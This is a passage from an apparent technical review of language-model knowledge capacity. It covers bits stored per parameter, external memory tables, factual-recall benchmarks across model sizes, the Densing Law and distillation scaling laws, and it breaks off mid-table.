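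The two accounts imply different kinds of loss gap. A small model that omits features would resemble the earlier student B, which matches the large model except on what it never learned, while one that blurs features would be closer to student A, which is slightly wrong everywhere. Even when features overlap heavily, the most common ones have the most distinct directions and the rarer ones overlap more, so predictions still degrade most in rare cases.

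Gu and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies suggests that a small model omits isolated facts rather than blurring them. A test of exact answers could miss faint traces of the facts, but the model's loss on the biographies, which would reveal such traces, showed the same abrupt threshold. Invented biographies are an extreme case, though, because nothing else in the training text helps to predict them. Liu and colleagues' simplified model is also limited as evidence, because it reconstructs its input instead of predicting text. A real small model might do both, blurring the patterns that many texts share and omitting isolated facts.

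## How many facts a model can store, and what external memory adds

Gu and colleagues used invented biographies to test which isolated facts a small model learns. Researchers can also use similar biographies to measure how many facts a model of a given size can store. If they draw the facts at random, they know exactly how much information the facts contain, and a model can learn them only by memorising. The information in real facts is hard to measure, because real facts overlap and partly predict one another.

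### Counting the bits in invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million people. A program chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun at random from fixed lists. Recording one of 200 cities takes log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits, and recording all six choices takes 47.6 bits per person. The biographies also name the city where each person works, but this adds no information because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters.

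After training, the researchers added up the model's loss on only the tokens that state these facts, ignoring phrases such as "was born on". For N people,

stored bits = N × (47.6 − average loss per person, in bits)

A model that has stored only the lists of options, and nothing about any individual, has a loss of 47.6 bits per person. The loss falls to zero if the model has stored every detail. Partial knowledge is included, so narrowing the birth city from 200 options to two equally likely ones counts as 6.6 of the 7.6 bits. The full calculation also adds a few bits per person for the names.

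Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters and presented each person's facts 1,000 times in varied wording. The best models of every size stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The number and width of the layers hardly affected this amount. Rounding the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced it, so the models stored about a quarter of what 8-bit numbers could hold in principle.

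Most of the models could also use the facts they had memorised. After brief extra training on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half almost as well as they could complete the original biographies.

### Exposure and competing text

A model can store fewer facts when they appear less often in training or are mixed with other text. Each appearance of a fact counts as one exposure. The table converts Allen-Zhu and Li's approximate results into the number of people whose facts a model can store per billion parameters, at 48 bits per person.

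| Rest of the training text | Exposures per useful fact | Bits per parameter | People per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 2 | 42 million |
| None | 100 | 1 | 21 million |
| 7/8 about people who hardly ever recur | 1,000 | 0.8 | 16 million |
| 7/8 about people who hardly ever recur | 100 | 0.05 | 1 million |
| The same, with a marker before each useful biography | 100 | 0.5 | 10 million |
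| 7/8 about the same 1,000 people | 100 | 1 | 21 million |

The people who rarely recur appear less than once each on average, so the model learns almost nothing about them. Yet their biographies reduce its capacity for useful facts twentyfold when each useful fact is seen 100 times. Repeating biographies of the same 1,000 people throughout training does no harm. Both results fit Huang and colleagues' account, in which text that a model has not yet learned overwrites rare facts. Putting a marker in front of useful text prevents most of the damage, and in practice the marker could be a website's name.

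Mixture-of-experts models store facts in nearly all their parameters, including those that a given token doesn't use. One design with 32 experts per layer used 8.8% of its parameters for each token, but its capacity per total parameter was lower than an ordinary model's by a factor of only 1.3. The total number of parameters is therefore a better guide to how many facts such a model can store than the number used per token.

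### Why random strings give a higher figure

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, reported a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. To measure how much a model had stored, they subtracted its total loss after training from the information in the strings. The stored amount rose as they added strings, then levelled off. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so the models used little of the extra precision for storage.

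The biography figure counts facts that a model can connect to a name, while the string figure counts any improvement in predicting the next token of a fixed sequence. Training length also differed. A set of strings just large enough to fill one of Morris and colleagues' 7-million-parameter models would have appeared about 57,000 times in training, compared with 1,000 times for the biographies.

It isn't clear which difference matters most. Varied wording probably isn't the cause, since Allen-Zhu and Li found a slightly lower capacity when each biography had only one wording. Longer training is a plausible cause, because raising exposures from 100 to 1,000 doubled the capacity for biographies, but newer results count against it. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, 2026) trained small models for up to 40,000 exposures on random facts of the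 form "Paris, capital of, France". They searched for the smallest model that recalled every fact and found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger datasets. Their test gave no credit for partial recall, so it doesn't directly check the 3.6 figure.

Basareh and colleagues' main claim is that the number of facts a model can hold grows exponentially with its width. This is compatible with a fixed capacity per parameter because the claim leaves out the embedding table, which has a row of parameters for every entity and relation in the data. For the largest dataset, of 49,920 facts, the table had about 316,000 parameters, compared with only 4,617 in the rest of the network. The table grows with the number of entities, so the total number of parameters still rises roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

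### Room for 42 million people or 42 billion

At 2 bits per parameter, a 1-billion-parameter model can hold 2 billion bits, which is enough for about 42 million biographies of 48 bits each. A 1-trillion-parameter model can hold about 42 billion such biographies. If both are full, the small model holds 0.1% as many facts as the larger one. The percentage would be the same at 3.6 bits per parameter.

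This is compatible with the earlier estimate that the small model captures 91% to 96% of the large model's improvement in average loss, although the two look very different. A missing fact adds a lot of loss when it is needed, but it is seldom needed. A model that knows nothing about a person incurs an extra 48 bits, or 33 nats, of loss on that person's biography. If one such biography appears in every 10,000 tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.003 nats per token, about 1% of the estimated gap of 0.325.

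The small model would also correctly answer much more than 0.1% of the questions people actually ask if it stored the best-known people. If the frequency of questions about the k-th best-known person is proportional to 1/k, the top 42 million would account for 72% of all questions about the 42 billion.

The trillion-parameter figure extrapolates to a model 2,000 times larger than the largest in the biography experiments, and it assumes that this model is full of such facts. Real training sets are probably too small to fill it at this rate. Presenting 42 billion biographies 1,000 times each, at about 70 tokens per biography, would take roughly 3,000 trillion tokens, whereas DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, trained its V4.1-Flash model on 45 trillion. The calculation therefore compares the storage capacities of two models rather than what real models know. For real facts, *Incompressible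 Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters, though Basareh and colleagues argue that this estimate relied on too little training.

### Why regularities escape the limit

A counting argument limits how many arbitrary facts a model can store. If each of P parameters is a b-bit number, the model has at most 2^(bP) possible states. There are 2^(48N) possible sets of biographies for N named people. If 48N exceeds bP, there are more sets than states, so no training method could ensure that the model recalls whichever set it was trained on. For 8-bit parameters, this limit is 8 bits per parameter, while training has achieved 2 in practice.

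A model can avoid this limit when a rule replaces many separate facts. There are 81 million ways to add one four-digit number to another, but one short procedure gives every answer. A small model with room for that procedure can match a large one on all of these sums.

Many facts can be partly predicted from other facts. Basareh and colleagues tested two kinds of regularity. In one dataset, every relation worked in both directions, as with siblings. In another, one relation followed from two others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". For datasets of 360 facts or more, memorising these facts took a smaller model than memorising the same number of random facts. This advantage disappeared when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, so a model large enough to represent a regularity may not learn it in training.

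Morris and colleagues found that models trained on small datasets of ordinary text memorised individual passages. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model retained less about particular passages and began to learn general patterns and predict unseen text better.

### Using the same parameters more often

If storage depends on the number of parameters but rules depend partly on computation, then running the same parameters repeatedly should help with rules but not storage. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern. Its Ouro models send each token through the same stack of layers up to four times. Capacity was about 2 bits per parameter with or without looping, but looping greatly improved performance on tasks that combine several facts, such as working out where a person's manager was born.

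Ouro models, which pass their input through the same parameters four times, matched ordinary models about three times their size on most benchmarks. The Ouro models had 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, and the ordinary models had 4 billion and 8 billion. Four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 5.6 billion, so looping saves memory but not computation. The ordinary models were also trained on different data, which may explain part of the result.

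### Keeping rare facts outside the small model

A small model could look up the facts it has no room to store. Retro, a 2022 system, consulted a large database of text while making predictions. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. Both methods store facts as raw text, which takes up far more space than learned parameters do.

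In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) stored the extra knowledge as parameters. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 topics, divided each into 16 narrower ones, and repeated this until they had 65,536 topics. Topics can have their own blocks of parameters, with larger blocks for broader topics. For each question, the system loads the blocks for the matching topics and adds them to the small model. A 160-million-parameter model loads about 18 million extra parameters from a bank of 4.6 billion.

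As a control, the researchers trained a "generic" block of the same size, which the model uses for every question. The difference between the two versions therefore shows the effect of fetching knowledge relevant to the question. All models in this table trained on 2.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Common-knowledge tests | Specific-knowledge tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters, generic block | 47.9% | 35.7% | 16.7 |
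| 160 million parameters, fetched blocks | 48.7% | 40.3% | 14.2 |
| 410 million parameters, no memory | 53.2% | 41.1% | 13.8 |

With the generic block, the small model trails the larger one by a little over 5 points on tests of both specific and common knowledge. Fetching closes 85% of the gap on specific knowledge but only 15% of the gap on common knowledge. A topic-based memory could therefore supply most of what the small model lacked on the specific-knowledge tests.

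The pattern held for bigger models. For a 410-million-parameter model, fetching added 4.1 points on specific knowledge and 0.6 on common knowledge; for a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the gains were 3.6 and 0.1. These categories are rough, because the specific-knowledge group includes some tests of everyday reasoning. The Wikipedia result overstates the memory's benefit, because the system chose the blocks using the whole article, including the words it had yet to predict.

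Asking for atomic numbers separates rare facts from common ones more cleanly. For the 20% of elements that appear least often in the training text, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 17% without memory and 83% with it. Lack of space can't explain the lower score, because the atomic numbers of all 118 elements take up about 800 bits and a model of that size can hold billions. Meta's Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, got 96.6% of the atomic numbers right without added memory.

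Pouransari and colleagues attribute the failure to forgetting. Every training document changes the main model's parameters, but a specialised memory block changes only when a document concerns its topic, so unrelated documents can't erase what it has learned. External memory therefore adds storage capacity and protects rare facts from being forgotten during training.

The memory bank has 4.6 billion parameters, 11 times as many as the 410-million-parameter model whose specific knowledge it nearly matches, so it doesn't compress that knowledge into less space. The saving comes from keeping most of the bank in slow, cheap storage.

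Pouransari and colleagues also compared their learned memory with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the passages raised the specific-knowledge score from 46.9% to 49.2%, and the learned memory raised it to 52.4%. The model with learned memory had trained on twice as many tokens, which gave it an advantage. The two methods can be combined. A 410-million-parameter model scored 41.6% with passages, 44.5% with learned memory and 45.7% with both.

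### Lookup tables in large models

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University, 2026) describes a different kind of memory, called Engram. Engram uses the last two or three tokens to look up rows of parameters in a large table. A gate (a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the context) then determines how strongly those rows affect the prediction. To compare models of equal size, the researchers removed some experts from a mixture-of-experts model and used the 5.7 billion freed parameters for the table. They also trained a version with a bigger table.

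| Test | No table, 26.7 billion parameters | Table, 26.7 billion parameters | Bigger table, 39.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (little-known people and things) | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |

At equal size, the table hardly improved recall of rare facts, while reasoning improved by 5 points. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that experts already store facts efficiently, so replacing experts with a table adds little storage capacity. Cheng and colleagues suggest that reasoning improved because an ordinary model uses several early layers to recognise a phrase such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", and a table that supplies the phrase's meaning frees those layers for other work. Consistent with this, the fifth layer of the model with a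 table most resembled about the twelfth layer of the model without one.

When the researchers switched off the table in the trained model, it kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, so the table held many of the facts. But this test exaggerates how much a model needs a table to store facts. The TriviaQA score fell to 29% of its original 50.7%, or about 15%. The model trained without a table scored 48.8%, so it stored many of the same facts elsewhere.

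DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, has 196 billion parameters in Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of the model. When Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set these tables to zero in *Let the Gate Decide*, the model's PopQA score fell from 52.4% to 15.6%. Its answers were still well formed but had the wrong facts. Storing the tables at about one bit per number instead lowered the score by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 points on the most popular.

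Gate values were also higher for rare names. For the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate was 0.035 at *The* and 0.20 to 0.26 at the three tokens of *Pianoplayers*. Across 4,000 PopQA questions, word pairs that appeared more than 1,000 times in a sample of text accounted for 32% of one group of lookups but, by Chen and colleagues' estimate, only 3.8% of that group's influence on the model's output.

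### What memory does not repair

A bigger store of facts can't replace the computation needed to use them. Cheng and colleagues varied how a model's inactive parameters were divided between experts and the table. Loss was lowest with about 20% to 25% of those parameters in the table. Larger shares raised the loss because they left too few experts for reasoning that depends on context.

The rows an Engram table retrieves depend only on the last few tokens. In the earlier company report example, the words before *rose* or *fell* would retrieve the same rows whatever figures appeared many pages earlier. The table doesn't contain the answer, so the rest of the network must still find those figures and compare them. The table can make this easier by freeing capacity for distant text. In a test of finding several items in a long document, accuracy rose from 84% to 97%.

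Memory also doesn't guarantee expert knowledge. DeepSeek reports that even with its tables, V4.1-Flash trails much larger models on scientific tasks that require specialist knowledge and many steps of work. These tasks require both knowing the relevant facts and combining them, so a low score could result from a weakness in either.

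## Factual and reasoning tests across released models

Experiments with invented biographies measure how much a model can store. To find out which real facts models have learned, researchers ask released models factual questions. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in the training text. A document counted as relevant if it mentioned the people, places or things in both the question and its answer. Models of up to 176 billion parameters were more accurate on questions with more relevant documents, and the paper gives evidence that the link is causal.

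Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy improved slowly with size. In BLOOM, an open family, each tenfold increase in model size added about the same number of percentage points to accuracy on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few relevant documents. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 were also most accurate on well-known subjects and least accurate on obscure ones, though even GPT-4 correctly answered only 48% of general-knowledge questions about the best-known group.

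A well-known subject can also have little-known facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li tested 201 models, partly on questions about places and institutions. For the most prominent group of places and institutions, models correctly answered 73% of questions asking for a name, but only 47% of those asking for a founding or opening year. For the most obscure group, the figures were 30% and 26%. Most texts about a famous bridge mention its name and few mention the year it opened, so accuracy probably depends on how often the fact appears in text rather than how often its subject does.

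### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions, and most of the others come from Wikidata or ask about the work of computer scientists. Li sorted the questions using six reference models, from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question went into the tier of the weakest reference model that answered it correctly, or into tier 7 if none did. Li later removed 89 questions that were ambiguous or whose recorded answer was wrong.

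A model's overall score is its average accuracy across the seven tiers, with refusals and wrong answers both counting as zero. For 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the best fit was

score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

in percentage points, with an R² of 0.91. The formula gives 24% for a 1-billion-parameter model and 72% for a 1-trillion-parameter one. By this measure the small model has a third of the large one's knowledge, although it captures more than 90% of the improvement in average loss. The third is no more fundamental than the 90%, because it depends on giving obscure questions as much weight as easy ones. Results for three models show how much the share changes from tier to tier.

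| Tier | Example of a question | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Kimi K2, 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 87% | 98% | 99% |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 60% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 13% | 84% | 97% |
| 4 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 5% | 71% | 85% |
| 5 | Founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine | 0% | 30% | 69% |
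| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 0% | 10% | 22% |
| 7 | River into which the Bolshaya Khopa flows | 0% | 6% | 12% |

Within a tier, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as models grow, similar to the curves Wang and colleagues fitted to single tokens. A tenfold increase in size adds about 7 points in tier 1, where most models already score near the top, 30 points in tier 4, and only 2 in tier 7. The overall score rises steadily because, at each model size, a different tier is on the steep part of its curve.

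Very low scores in the hard tiers mean little. Google's 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 scored 12% in tier 7, the same as Kimi K2, although it scored only 30% in tier 1. Lucky guesses probably explain the result, because the smaller Gemma models almost never refuse to answer, and answers get half credit for naming a researcher's field without supporting detail.

Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, total size predicted the score better than active size did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This agrees with the biography experiments, in which experts that a given token didn't use still stored facts. Benjamin and Lawrence, who reanalysed the first version of the test in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), point out that the two R² values exaggerate the difference, because most of the active sizes lie between about 10 and 40 billion parameters and such a narrow range by itself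 lowers R². When they used the fit to estimate the size of a model left out of it, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 using total size and 1.69 using active size.

### How the choice of questions favours a size trend

Li dropped about 15% of candidate questions that a weaker reference model had answered correctly and a stronger one had not, because such questions are often ambiguous. But dropping them also builds a trend with model size into the test.

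As an extreme example, suppose all six reference models are equally accurate, and each answers any question correctly half the time, at random. There are 64 possible patterns of right and wrong answers, and the rule keeps only seven of them. On the questions it keeps, the model ranked weakest is right one time in seven and the model ranked strongest is right six times in seven.

A model not used in the selection would still score 50% on those questions, whatever its size. The rule therefore mainly distorts the scores of the reference models, only five of which are among the 93 in the fit. When Li left each model out in turn and predicted it from the others, the R² was still 0.907. But models related to a reference model may get the same questions right and wrong. The tier 5 reference was Kimi K2.5, a later version of Kimi K2, so Kimi K2's 69% in that tier may be too high. The rule would also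 remove any type of question on which large models generally do worse, such as one with a popular wrong answer.

The choice of models also affects the fit. The 93 exclude some open models that refused unusually often or that later training had damaged. In a slightly larger set of 100 open models, size alone gave an R² of 0.815. None of this could plausibly produce a rise from 24% to 72%, but the headline figure overstates how closely knowledge follows size.

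Benjamin and Lawrence also found that 131 of the original 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. For example, the answer to a question about which country Cape Simpson is in was listed as "Greenland", though there are other Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. In their reanalysis, score was still related to model size, with an R² of 0.78 to 0.92 depending on the scoring, but the estimated sizes of closed models changed substantially. They estimated GPT-5.5 at about 1.5 trillion parameters, compared with 9.7 trillion in the first version of Li's paper and 4.7 trillion in the revised one, and they don't trust their own figure either.

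### Knowing a fact and declining to answer

A low score can mean that a model doesn't know the answers or that it won't give them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73% on Li's test, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 51%. In tier 5, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for 3.7 Sonnet. On the questions it attempted, 3.7 Sonnet earned about 90% of the available credit, so it was mostly recalling facts rather than guessing. Sonnet 4 may well have learned the same facts, but we can't tell from questions it refused to answer.

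Badhe and colleagues attribute such refusals to the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. That training penalises wrong answers, so models learn to hedge or abstain on obscure questions. How often they do so varies greatly between models. When GPT-4.1 didn't get a tier 5 to 7 question right, it gave a wrong answer rather than refusing 98% to 99% of the time. When the small GPT-5 models, mini and nano, didn't get one right, they gave a wrong answer 3% to 4% of the time.

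Changing the penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models, even though their answers stay the same. With no penalty, GPT-4.1's score matches that of an open model with 2.2 trillion parameters, and Claude Opus 4.7's matches that of one with 538 billion. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, both match a model with 1.2 trillion. With a heavier penalty, Opus 4.7 scores higher than GPT-4.1.

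Even when a model always answers, accuracy measures only its first choice. Suppose a small model gives the correct founding year a probability of 30% and a wrong year 35%. Li ran every model at the setting that picks the most likely token, so this model would score zero, as would one that spread its probability evenly over 500 years. But its loss on the correct answer would be 1.2 nats, compared with 6.2 for the uninformed model. Accuracy can miss a good deal of partial knowledge, and loss gives a fairer comparison when the probabilities are available.

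A harder test of fidelity is whether two models make the same mistakes. Li took questions from tiers 5 and 6 that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often their answers matched. The rate was 56% for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which probably share most of their parameters, while the median for pairs of models from different developers was zero. These comparisons often use only a few dozen questions, but they suggest that a small model's guesses about obscure facts are of little use for predicting those of a large model trained separately.

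### The Densing Law

On tests of reasoning and programming, small models have improved much faster. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measure the improvement by a model's capability density:

density = effective size / actual size

The effective size is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to reach the same benchmark score. If a 4-billion-parameter model scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model would, its effective size is 12 billion and its density, the ratio of effective to actual size, is 3. The conversion from score to effective size uses two fitted curves. The first relates size to loss on the benchmark answers and was fitted to six small models trained for this purpose. The second relates loss to score and was fitted using stronger models. The second curve is used to estimate the loss that corresponds to a model's score,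 and the first to find the reference model size that would have that loss.

They applied the scale to 29 open models and five benchmarks covering exam questions, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density rose from below 0.1 in February 2023, with the first Llama models, to about 3 for the best small models of 2024, doubling roughly every 3.3 months. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports a doubling time of 3.5 months from a later version of the work, which covers models up to April 2025. A thousandfold reduction in parameters is about ten halvings, so if the trend continued, a 1-billion-parameter model would match the scores of today's densest 1-trillion-parameter model in just under three years.

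The law is an observed trend with several weaknesses. The largest of the six reference models had only 0.8 billion parameters, so the effective size of any large model is extrapolated. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers train on text resembling the benchmarks, which can inflate scores. They attribute much of the growth in density to more and cleaner training data. The first Llama models trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so part of the gain came from training a model of a given size with more computation. Distillation from larger models may also have contributed, although most of the compressed models they examined were less dense than the originals.

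### No matching trend for obscure facts

To test whether factual recall follows the same law, Li added release dates to the fit, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If effective size doubled every 3.5 months, the score of a model of fixed size would rise by 1.29 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Even at the top of that interval, effective size would double only every 14 months. Google's Gemma models are typical. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 43%, Gemma 3 at the same size scored 47%, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 also scored 47%.

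Benjamin and Lawrence tested this result by allowing each developer its own baseline, dropping the reference models and changing the scoring, and the monthly trend stayed close to zero. The first version of the test, which penalised wrong answers but not refusals, also showed no upward trend. This is evidence against the possibility that a growing tendency to refuse was hiding growing knowledge.

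The two studies also track different models. Xiao and colleagues follow the densest model at each date, while Li averages over all models. Averaging doesn't explain why Li finds no trend for facts, because the same method finds strong trends on other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Content | Open models with published scores | R² with model size | Monthly gain at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.904 | 0.03 points |
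| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.705 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 25 | 0.689 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 30 | 0.520 | 1.99 points |

At a fixed model size, GPQA scores rise by about 24 points a year. The developers reported these scores themselves. Ten models are too few for SimpleQA's flat trend to be strong evidence on its own, but the trend matches the result from Li's much larger test.

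Both findings can be true. Better training can teach a small model a rule that covers many cases, such as how to add four-digit numbers, but the model can't work out the founding year of Eliot, Maine, from a rule. Benjamin and Lawrence add that the Densing Law was never meant to cover factual recall, so Li's result limits the law's scope without refuting it.

Storage limits alone don't explain the flat recall, though. At 2 bits per parameter, Llama 3.2 could hold 2 billion bits, yet it missed 40% of the tier 2 questions, which cover fairly common knowledge. A likelier cause is that a model learns a fact only if it appears often enough in the training data. Gu and colleagues found that this minimum frequency depends on the mix of training data as well as on model size. The flat trend shows that developers haven't brought more obscure facts above that threshold, but it doesn't show how far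 they could.

### Tasks that need both knowledge and reasoning

Few real tasks test only reasoning or only recall. If the distinction is sound, mixed tasks should fall between the extremes, and to some extent they do. Scores on the two exam benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA, depend less on size than SimpleQA scores do, and they improve faster at a fixed size. But GPQA scores improve fastest of all, even though GPQA also requires expert knowledge. MMLU scores may improve more slowly partly because a model that already gets most questions right has little room to improve. The order of the benchmarks therefore only modestly supports a clean split between reasoning and recall.

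Gaps in a model's knowledge matter more when a task requires several facts. Llama 3.2 answered 60% of tier 2 questions correctly, and Kimi K2 answered 99%. If a problem required three such facts, and knowing one was independent of knowing the others, Llama 3.2 would know all three 22% of the time and Kimi K2 97%. With three tier 3 facts, the figures would be 0.2% and 91%. Better reasoning can't make up for the missing facts unless the model can infer them or look them up.

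Examples from medicine and law show that strong general reasoning can coexist with gaps in specialised knowledge. Badhe and colleagues describe a study in which open models failed to identify about 60% of patients' rare diseases, even when the prompt included the relevant symptoms. The models apparently lacked the knowledge to link those symptoms to the disease. Models can also do well on bar exams and still give made-up answers about local statutes or lower-court procedures. Neither example compares models of different sizes, so they don't show how these gaps vary with size.

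Reasoning can help a model recall a fact. Li compared 30 models with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Thinking raised the overall score by an average of 2.3 points, with the largest gains in tiers 3 and 4 and none in tier 7. Working through related facts may lead a model to one it has stored but wouldn't have produced immediately. More steps don't help if it never stored the fact. OpenAI's Pro models, which use more computation on each answer, mostly scored only about 1 point higher than the standard versions.

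### Small and large models from one developer

Comparing models from the same developer removes some differences in data and training methods. Li's results for three single-developer model families show the same loss of rare facts, with one exception.

| Model | Total parameters | Tier 1 | Tier 3 | Tier 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 81% | 9% | 1% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 98% | 64% | 15% | 47% |
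| GPT-5.4 nano | Undisclosed | 95% | 59% | 6% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Undisclosed | 100% | 91% | 53% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | Undisclosed | 100% | 97% | 72% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 99% | 99% | 78% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 99% | 90% | 34% | 60% |

GPT-5.4 nano nearly matches the full model on common knowledge but scores less than a tenth as high in tier 5, either because it lacks the knowledge or because it declines to answer. Its overall score matches the formula's prediction for an open model with 10 billion parameters. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the real size, and frequent refusals would make this estimate of its size too low.

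DeepSeek V4 Pro is nearly six times larger than V4 Flash, yet it scored 15 points lower when both models answered without thinking. With thinking switched on, Pro scored 77% and Flash 73%. The larger model had evidently stored the facts but often failed to produce them in its direct answers, so comparing only those answers would make the smaller model appear to know more.

Differences between developers add further noise. For nine open models out of ten, Li's formula estimates size from score only to within a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. That range corresponds to about 8 percentage points of accuracy above or below the formula's line, which is half the effect of a tenfold difference in size.

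## What distillation transfers from teacher to student

Distillation goes back to 2006, when Bucilă and colleagues showed that one small model could learn much of what a large collection of models had learned. Hinton and colleagues introduced its now standard form in 2015, in which the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. In language models, distillation can reduce the amount of text a student needs, but there is little sign that it raises the limit that the student's size sets on how well it can predict.

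### Learning from whole predictions

At each position in the text, the basic loss is

distillation loss = −Σ p(y) × ln q(y)

where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token y, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. This equals the teacher's entropy plus the KL divergence from teacher to student. The student can't change the teacher's entropy, so it can lower the loss only by lowering the divergence. In the kettle example, the loss is 0.802 + 0.085 = 0.887 nats.

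A student learns more per token of text from a full set of probabilities than from the one token that came next, because the probabilities are less noisy. Training moves the student's score for each possible next token in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own. Ordinary training uses a target of 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others, while distillation uses the teacher's probabilities as the targets.

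| Target | Push on *stove* | Push on *table* | Push on *floor* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word was *stove* | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Next word was *table* | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Next word was *floor* | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Average, if the words occur 70%, 20% and 10% of the time | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Teacher's probabilities | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

If the teacher's probabilities are right, training on them changes the student in the same way, on average, as training on ordinary text. Ordinary text conveys those probabilities only over many similar sentences, while the teacher provides them for a single sentence. If the teacher's probabilities are wrong, the student learns the errors just as efficiently.

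Noise reduction is one of several proposed explanations for why distillation works, and researchers don't agree on which matters most. Hinton and colleagues emphasised "dark knowledge", the information in how a teacher ranks the wrong answers. They divided both models' scores by a temperature above 1, which flattens the distributions and gives the wrong answers more weight.

### A formula for the student's loss

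The largest controlled study of distillation for language models comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities, at a temperature of 1, which worked best. Each teacher had trained on a separate part of the text. The researchers fitted this formula to 697 distillation runs:

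L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T/(d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A′/N^α′ + B′/D^β′)^γ′

- L_S is the student's loss on real text and L_T is the teacher's. Everything after the first L_T is the amount by which the student falls short of the teacher.
- L_T^(−c₀) grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.
- The factor in square brackets compares the teacher with L̃_S, the loss the student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. With the fitted constants, it is near 1 for a much better teacher, about 0.1 for one that is only as good as the student would be, and near 0 for a worse one.
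- The last factor shrinks as the student's size N and its number of training tokens D increase, much as in the ordinary scaling law.

The other symbols are fitted constants. The teacher's size doesn't appear, because it affected the student only through the teacher's own loss. A large, undertrained teacher and a smaller, well-trained one with the same loss produce equally good students.

The published constants give the following losses for a 1-billion-parameter student, assuming each teacher was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The rows for teachers above 12.6 billion parameters are extrapolations.

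| Teacher | Teacher's loss | Student's loss, 20 billion tokens | Student's loss, 512 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | | 2.37 | 2.16 |
| 1 billion parameters | 2.37 | 2.40 | 2.38 |
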